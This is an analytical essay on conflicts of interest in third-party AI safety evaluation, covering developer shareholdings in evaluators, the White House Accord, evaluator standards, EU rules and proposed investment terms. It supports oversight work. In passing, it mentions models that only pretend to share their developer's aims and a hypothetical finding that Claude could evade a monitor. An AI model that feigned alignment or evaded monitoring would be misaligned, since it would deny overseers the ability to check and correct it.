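Type A inspectors also cannot design or maintain what they inspect. Goodfire is helping OpenAI debug training runs, so it would fail this condition there even if Anthropic sold its shares in Goodfire. An inspection certificate would show which type of inspector issued it, information that OpenAI's title "embedded assessor" does not give.

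### What the White House Accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a frontier AI company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

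The companies have promised independent assessments, but Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The accord does leave these points undefined, but the remedies Desai proposes call for caution because Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain customers from stricter standards.

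For example, Meta could hire Scale AI. The accord has no ownership test that would stop it.

In early December, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

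At least two of the six already use outside evaluators. OpenAI says its four embedded assessors, including Goodfire, are part of how it keeps its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic has named METR, Accenture (which it pays), and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face would be an interesting test of any ownership rule. Google, Amazon and Nvidia bought shares in it in 2023, and Google and Amazon together own 28% of Anthropic. If they still have their Hugging Face shares, two of Hugging Face's owners would also be large owners of the company being tested if it evaluated Anthropic. The stakes in Hugging Face are probably small, since all the investors in the 2023 round together bought about 5% of the company ($235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion). Hugging Face would probably not even have to disclose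 them under the EU's thresholds for rating agencies.

Desai points to one attempt to bring established rules into AI assurance. The accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC have announced a joint service that combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with AIUC's quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The accountants' own independence rules apply to the SOC 2 examination, but those rules do not automatically determine who may invest in AIUC, whose backers include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann.

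### Anthropic's criteria and METR's terms

Anthropic published its own conditions for evaluators on 15 October 2026. One is that evaluators should have the expertise to recognise how a test can go wrong, including when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

Anthropic's rule that evaluators hold no "equity in the company they're evaluating" doesn't stop Anthropic from owning equity in its evaluators. METR could not evaluate Anthropic while holding Anthropic shares, but Goodfire could satisfy the rule while Anthropic held Goodfire shares. Anthropic's separate condition against financial or operational dependence could rule out some investments. An evaluator that needed more money from Anthropic to pay its staff would be financially dependent, but one that had received $1 million of a $50 million round from Anthropic would probably not be.

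The dependence condition is harder to apply to donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted gifts, and Transluce took no money from the companies. Anthropic's equity condition would not apply to Transluce, and it is a matter of judgement whether almost a third of its revenue amounts to dependence. An investor with 0.5% of a startup may have much less influence than donors who supply 32% of a nonprofit's income.

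METR's work at Anthropic is an example of the access a company will allow an evaluator in which it owns no stake. METR researchers have received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

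Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. The two terms are compatible if the removals are narrow. If METR concluded that Claude could evade a monitor, Anthropic might have the method removed but leave the conclusion. A broad power to redact would weaken METR's freedom to publish, because readers might see a conclusion without the evidence that made it alarming.

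OpenAI's terms limit publication in other ways. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns only from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

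METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. METR therefore has inside access to two direct competitors, and each must trust it with secrets the other would like to have. This is easier because neither company owns part of METR.

### What evaluators ask of one another

The AI Evaluator Forum published the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. Evaluators report against a checklist. The forum has twelve members. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

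AEF-1 requires, among other things, that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A stake that falls short of control only has to be disclosed, so Goodfire could evaluate both Claude and OpenAI's models if it disclosed Anthropic's stake.

Meta's stake in Scale is a harder case because it carries no votes, yet Meta employs Scale's chairman. The condition is about whether the developer exercised control, so an evaluator in Scale's position could argue that Meta has never used its influence. That argument would not work under the SEC and EU rules, because their specific limits apply whether or not an owner has ever interfered.

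Bak-Coleman found several other gaps. The checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. That wording misses an evaluator who left the developer last month or is negotiating for a job there. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

Such cases have already occurred. METR assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing while one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the employment question on the checklist, which was literally correct. It disclosed the talks in its disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. Another METR contributor helped with a report that covered OpenAI's models shortly after working at OpenAI.

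Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A venture firm that funds an evaluator and also owns part of a developer creates much the same problem. A careful evaluator would mention such a firm under AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, but a less careful one could answer all the specific questions without mentioning it.

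In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set a stricter condition for embedded evaluators. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to come from organisations that are not "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" and have no other significant commercial business with them. It also calls for evaluators to disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest.

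This covers the direction of ownership that Anthropic's equity condition omits. It does not specify how large a stake is too large. A company with 0.5% of a startup is one of its owners, but few people would describe the startup as "owned by" that company. The ban on other commercial business could be a bigger obstacle for Goodfire, which sells a platform for examining and changing models.

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

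AEF-1 and an assurance level cannot replace each other, because AEF-1 would help a reader judge whether the evaluator was free to report what it found, while an assurance level would help the reader judge how much the evaluator could have found.

### Europe has separate rules for three groups

The EU comes closest to publicly defining independence for AI evaluators. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for models that pose systemic risks. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that search for a suitable evaluator but cannot find one.

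If the EU excluded every startup with any developer's money in it, more companies might be able to use the second exception by showing that they could not find a qualified evaluator. Their models would then go without an outside test. A weaker ownership rule might produce more tests, but readers would have less reason to believe them.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is still working out its independence requirements for evaluators. It wants them to be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators, and they suggested criteria for financial and management independence. Its October report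 on the workshop gives its current views, which may change.

A score can reflect the difference between a 0.5% stake and a 49% stake, which the SEC's rule cannot. But good marks for expertise can offset bad marks for ownership and hide a serious conflict. The AI Office could avoid this by setting a separate minimum for independence.

The scoring system covers evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded two other groups from the workshop: experts whom the Commission itself appoints to evaluate a model, and members of its scientific panel.

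The Commission published draft rules for its appointed experts in March 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) reviews the draft for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The draft's list of relevant ties covers shared ownership, governance, management, personnel, resources and contracts over the previous 12 months, and closely resembles the list of threats to impartiality in ISO/IEC 17020. However, the Commission would only have to take these ties into account, so none would automatically disqualify an expert.

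Uuk objected that the draft omitted research funding, access to computing power and advisory roles, and did not require experts to declare their conflicts. Other EU agencies are stricter. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the drug industry within the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years, including financial investments.

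Uuk also recognised that the EU could run out of experts. The Future of Life Institute proposed banning current ties to any provider immediately but ignoring past ties until August 2028. After that, a conflict in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. The institute also wanted experts to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job with a provider, because the hope of a future job can affect a report as easily as a past one.

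Members of the scientific panel, which helps the AI Office enforce the EU's AI law, face stricter rules. They cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their interests, according to Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation. The article applies to individuals, so it does not address who owns an evaluator, but a panel member who worked for an evaluator part-owned by an AI company might still have an interest to declare.

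### Does any US law define an independent AI auditor?

New York City defines an independent auditor, though for a much narrower kind of AI. Since 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees. The city's rules use the SEC's language about "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool, work for its vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in the vendor.

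The city copied the ban on an auditor owning part of its client but not the SEC's ban on a client owning part of its auditor. A vendor could therefore own shares in the firm that audits its tool without breaking any of the specific exclusions, although the general test of impartial judgement might still disqualify the firm.

California's SB 1047 would have required large developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require those third parties to be independent, so a developer could comply by describing an assessment from a company it partly owned.

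### What if the owner is a rival?

Most of these rules concern ties between an examiner and the company it examines. They are less useful when the examiner's owner competes with that company, as when Goodfire examines OpenAI.

The SEC's ban on clients investing in their auditor would not stop Anthropic from owning part of the accounting firm that audited OpenAI. The EU's thresholds for rating agencies would not stop a bank from owning part of an agency that rated another bank. The general duty of impartiality would still apply in both cases.

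AEF-1 has the same gap. Bak-Coleman points out that its condition on control covers only the developer being evaluated, so Anthropic could control an organisation that evaluated OpenAI. If the shares were disclosed, OpenAI could refuse to work with the evaluator, but the public would have no such choice.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together, have a rule that covers ties to competitors. They treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. The member can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could apply the same rule to an employee or director with a stake in a rival developer. The rule is harder to apply to the evaluator as a whole, because a company cannot recuse itself from its own report.

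Older inspection rules were broader. The 1998 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 barred type A inspectors from involvement in the design or supply of "similar competitive items" as well as the items they inspected. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter restores some of that breadth by excluding evaluators owned or governed by any frontier AI company, including the host's rivals.

### How each rule would treat the three stakes

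The table assumes an evaluator is testing its investor's own models. The shared venture investor resembles Menlo and holds about 11% of the evaluator, one of the evaluator's board seats and 1.5% of the developer. "Silent" means no specific rule covers the stake, though a general duty to be impartial may still apply. The entries for rules outside AI show what would happen if evaluators adopted those rules.

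| Rule | Developer owns 0.5% | Developer owns 49%, as Meta does of Scale | Shared venture investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SEC Rule 2-01** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Silent, unless the investor has significant influence over the developer |
| **EU credit rating regulation** | Silent | Forbidden for new ratings | Silent; disclosable at 5% of both, forbidden at 10% of both |
| **ISO/IEC 17020, type A** | Allowed if the owner cannot influence results | Forbidden, given the shared executive | Forbidden unless the investor and its director cannot influence results |
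| **New York City bias audit rules** | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| **White House Accord** | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| **Anthropic's criteria** | Silent on the shares | Silent on the shares; forbidden if the evaluator depends on the developer | Silent |
| **AEF-1** | Disclosable | Disclosable; forbidden if the developer exercises control | Disclosable under the general duty, but no specific question |
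| **AI Evaluator Forum letter** | Unclear; at least disclosable | Forbidden on most readings | Disclosable as a potential conflict |
| **EU AI Office proposal** | Depends on the scoring | Probably forbidden as financial influence | Depends on the scoring |
| **EU draft for appointed experts** | Considered, not automatically forbidden | Considered, not automatically forbidden | Considered, not automatically forbidden |

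## Should a safety startup accept a frontier company's money, and on what terms?

Most of these rules give founders little help when a frontier AI company offers $1 million for 1% of their safety startup. Founders who have faced such an offer have disagreed about whether to accept it.

### The case for accepting

Goodfire accepted Anthropic's money, and the choice is easy to defend because safety research needs capital. Apollo Research refuses investments from companies it tests, but it too described this need when it became a for-profit company. It called safety research and tools "drastically behind" what frontier AI requires, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand.

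An AI company can also offer help that an ordinary investor can't. Its researchers know what goes wrong in training frontier models, so they can warn a startup about methods that work only on small models. Its reputation may help the startup attract staff and other investors.

A startup gives up little control by selling a small stake. On standard terms, an investor with 1% has no board seat and no veto. It can't take its money back after a harsh report, whereas a customer can decline to renew its contract. An evaluator that refuses the investment would still depend on the developer, which decides who can examine its unreleased models.

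Other sources of money have drawbacks too. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside. A small group of charities, companies and governments paid for much of the outside work. An evaluator that turns down $1 million from an AI company may therefore depend more on one of those charities.

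### Accepting within limits

Some organisations take developers' money but limit how much, or what the developer gets for it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, sells consulting to companies that build frontier models. Its policy, described in *We are committed to transparency*, limits income from all for-profit AI developers combined to 10% of its yearly revenue, so it could lose every one of those clients without having to close.

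FAR.AI has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Its policy lets it delay publishing a finding for safety reasons, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. FAR.AI admits a large gap in this policy, since confidentiality agreements often stop it from discussing its tests of unreleased models.

According to *Our funding*, Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with AI companies such as Google. After the FrontierMath dispute, it promised to tell contributors about such arrangements in advance.

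FAR.AI and Epoch AI are nonprofits, so their policies deal with fees and grants rather than shareholdings. The evaluators' standard AEF-1 comes closest to a policy of accepting shareholders within limits, since it bans control by the developer but does not ban a disclosed stake. Supporters of this approach can argue that every evaluator has some ties to the industry, and that a known, limited tie is better than losing an evaluator.

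### The case for refusing

If an evaluator is partly owned by a frontier company and finds that company's model safe, it can't prove that the ownership didn't influence the finding. This makes even an accurate report less useful, including to the company, which wanted outsiders to believe it.

Bak-Coleman makes the argument from appearance most forcefully, asking readers to imagine the same network of investors, charities and evaluators with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies. Few people would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to check an oil company if that company's investors funded the group. The example concerns donors, but the argument is even stronger when a developer directly owns shares in the evaluator.

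Several organisations have refused at least some of this money:

| Organisation | What it refuses | What it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Investments and miscellaneous grants from organisations it tests or expects to test | Fees from those organisations, at market rates |
| **AVERI** | Cash from frontier AI companies | Credits for using their models, and gifts from some of their staff |
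| **Transluce** | Payment from OpenAI for its current pilot there | Computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI |

Apollo Research charges fees because it thinks evaluators should earn fair pay for their work, at least until the field finds a better system.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit think tank that promotes audits of frontier AI and plans a few pilot audits of its own. It takes no cash from frontier AI companies, according to an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage reports in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor supplies most of its money. The donors include "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies"; METR would refuse gifts from the current employees. Another donor is the certifier AIUC, whose investors include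 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AVERI's policy therefore excludes the companies' own money but not all money connected to them.

Transluce wrote in a fundraising appeal on the website Manifund that donations let it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge". It was seeking $11 million for the year, and about 20% of its funding then came from sales and contracts. Donations can create their own conflicts of interest, though, as Transluce's reliance on gifts from Anthropic employees shows.

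### Where they really disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing startups that sell tools from those that sell evaluations. Toolmakers have a strong case for accepting the money, because buyers can try out the tool themselves. Readers of a safety report usually can't repeat the tests, so evaluators have a strong reason to refuse.

Startups that both run evaluations and sell tools, such as Apollo Research, are a harder case, because anyone who buys their shares owns part of both businesses. Such a startup could put the tools into a separate company and sell shares only in that one. This would help only if the two companies had different managers and the evaluator didn't need the toolmaker's profits.

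Nobody in this debate seems to think an evaluator could be 49% owned by an AI company and still be believed about that company's models, but people disagree about stakes of around 1%. Supporters are right that such a small stake gives the investor little control, but it usually brings the startup little money too. Goodfire could almost certainly have found another source for the 2% of its Series A that Anthropic reportedly provided, so the money itself is a weak reason for having accepted.

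Well-known startups, at least, seem able to raise money elsewhere. Apollo Research raised its seed round from the venture firm 50Y and about ten other investors, and had more offers than it could accept. None of the investors it named was a frontier AI company. A lesser-known evaluator might have no offer except the frontier company's, but it could still ask that company for a contract instead, which it could end more easily than a shareholding.

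The best remaining reason to accept is access to models, but evaluators can get that without selling shares. METR works inside Anthropic and Apollo Research inside OpenAI, and neither developer owns part of the evaluator it works with. An evaluator that can raise money from other investors should refuse, because selling a 1% stake would get it almost nothing it couldn't get another way.

### How is a fee different from a shareholding?

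Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is a useful comparison because Anthropic is paying for a service rather than buying shares. Anthropic announced the agreement on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards.

Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that pooled or government funding would be better, but the admission does not protect an Accenture employee who finds something embarrassing.

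Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc reported. This gives Accenture some protection, because Anthropic would not want to anger such a large customer. But Accenture also has a reason to judge Claude leniently, since a damning report would raise questions about its decision to rely on Claude. Accenture would have difficulty complying with the ban on other commercial business in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the day of the announcement.

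A fee and a shareholding put pressure on an evaluator in different ways. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year and is worth $50 million. One developer pays it $2 million a year for tests, and another has bought 1% of its shares for $500,000. After a harsh report, the first developer can cut the evaluator's income by a fifth by not renewing its contract, but the second can't take its money back and can only refuse to invest again.

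The fee is therefore the greater threat to an honest report on the developer's own model. But shares can last for years and give the developer an interest in everything the evaluator does, including its work on rivals. Although the evaluator can replace a client when a contract ends, it may not be able to remove a shareholder without that shareholder's consent.

A hint of future investment can also work like a bonus for a favorable result. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out any "payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". If a developer suggests it might lead the next funding round, the evaluator's managers may see that investment as a reward for favorable findings, even though no contract mentions one.

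An evaluator that refuses a frontier company's investment could still sign away its right to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets.

### Disclosure and recusal

If the startup discloses the investor's stake with every report, readers won't have to find out later, as many FrontierMath contributors did about OpenAI's role. But they may not know how much to discount the report, just as bond buyers apparently didn't know how much to discount Moody's ratings.

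A notice is more useful if it gives the size of the stake, the rights that come with it and how much the developer pays the evaluator. Transluce plans to publish related information about its OpenAI pilot, namely what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Recusal works well for individuals. If a staff member owns OpenAI shares, Apollo Research can take them off an OpenAI project and give the work to a colleague. Apollo's published rule covers financial interests, so it might not cover someone who used to do paid work for a developer. Bak-Coleman found such a case at Transluce, where a co-author of a report evaluating GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI.

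An evaluator could also recuse itself as a company by never judging its investor's models. This would prevent a lenient report on the investor, but the evaluator could still be too harsh on the investor's rivals. A developer could also avoid a tough evaluator by buying 1% of it. Because there are so few outside evaluators, the public might lose more from missing that evaluator's report than from getting a slightly lenient one.

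### Caps, sales and rival investors

A cap on ownership stops a developer from gradually gaining control of an evaluator, but the evaluator can still depend on the developer for income. A developer with 1% of the shares could also supply 60% of the revenue. An evaluator that caps ownership therefore also needs a cap on income from a developer, like FAR.AI's.

A stronger term would require the developer to sell its shares before an evaluation, so that it owns no part of the startup when the report comes out. But shares in a private startup are hard to sell quickly. The developer might also sell to a friendly fund or plan to buy back in later, and it would still have any information it got as an owner. The sale needs to happen well before the tests, to a buyer with no ties to the developer.

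Having several rival investors helps when the evaluator compares their models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each owned 1%, the other two would object to a ranking that unfairly favoured one. It helps much less with findings that hurt the whole industry, such as evidence that no current safeguard can stop a certain attack. All three would prefer a mild report, and a developer that hadn't invested might get harsher treatment. Each investor would also hope to learn the others' secrets through the evaluator.

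### Taking the choice away from the developer

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors. An assessor could then lose its next job over a harsh report only if the fund agreed. Assessors would also rotate, so that none worked with the same company for too long.

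Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies each spend an estimated $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year alongside Accenture, so the companies could afford considerably more.

A pool would still leave evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole, and companies could threaten to leave if it kept choosing evaluators they disliked. It also would not replace investors, because a startup might need $20 million to hire staff before it earns any fees from assessments.

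A public body could assign the evaluators instead, so that developers could not reward a lenient one with more work. Developers could not leave the scheme if the law required them to take part. The body would still need to know who owned each evaluator, since it could otherwise assign Scale AI to test Meta's models. It would also need the power to make developers open their systems, and enough expertise to recognise a weak evaluation.

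Brundage has suggested an AI version of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, which could pay higher salaries than government and have the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. That would make careless or biased work riskier for auditors, though inspectors would have trouble noticing when an evaluator chose not to run a serious test.

Only a sale removes the developer's ownership. A pool or public body reduces the developer's power over future work, and the other safeguards mostly reduce bias or make it easier to notice.

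### Terms for a 1% stake

Suppose an evaluator is raising $20 million at a post-money valuation of $100 million. In January 2027, a developer offers $1 million of that for a 1% stake. The evaluator expects to test the developer's models for the first time in January 2029. It would do better to sell that 1% to another investor, but if it can't find one, it could offer the developer these terms:

1. **Size.** The developer can never own more than 1%, counting loans, notes and shares held by funds it controls. Its shares carry no votes, and it has no right to buy more or to match a takeover offer.
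2. **Information.** The developer receives one figure a year, the estimated value of its shares. It gets no accounts, board papers or observer, and waives its legal right to inspect company records.
3. **Future money.** The developer won't invest again or discuss buying the evaluator until at least 12 months after the evaluator's first report on its models.
4. **Income.** The developer and its affiliates supply no more than 10% of the evaluator's yearly revenue.
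5. **Sale.** The developer must sell its shares at least 12 months before testing begins. The round's lead investor, which must have no significant stake in any frontier AI company, agrees now to buy them for the original price plus 5% a year.
6. **Rivals.** Until the sale, the evaluator tests a rival's model only if the rival knows about the stake and agrees. An unconnected evaluator repeats a sample of the tests before publication.
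7. **Publication.** The developer has 30 days to request the removal of trade secrets or security details. It can't remove a conclusion, and the report states where any removal weakened the evidence.
8. **Enforcement.** A director with no ties to the developer or the other investors settles disputes, and the evaluator publishes these terms in full.

Apollo Research offers a model for the last term. It reserves some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and can put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project.

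Under these terms, the developer would sell in January 2028 for $1.05 million. If the shares were worth $2 million, it would miss out on $950,000. If they were worth $400,000, the lead investor would lose $650,000, which is why it has to commit at the start. A developer that mainly wants the evaluator to exist might accept the terms, but one that wants profit, information or influence probably wouldn't, and the evaluator would learn that before taking its money.

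The reports published in 2029 would carry a notice such as "The developer owned 1% of our shares from January 2027 to January 2028. It had no vote and saw no unpublished results. It supplied 4% of our revenue last year."

These terms can't stop an employee from hoping for a job at the developer, or the developer from refusing to let the evaluator test its next model. They also take time to work. If the first test were due in June 2027, the developer would have to sell its shares before it had bought them. In that case, the evaluator should turn down the $1 million and raise $19 million instead.
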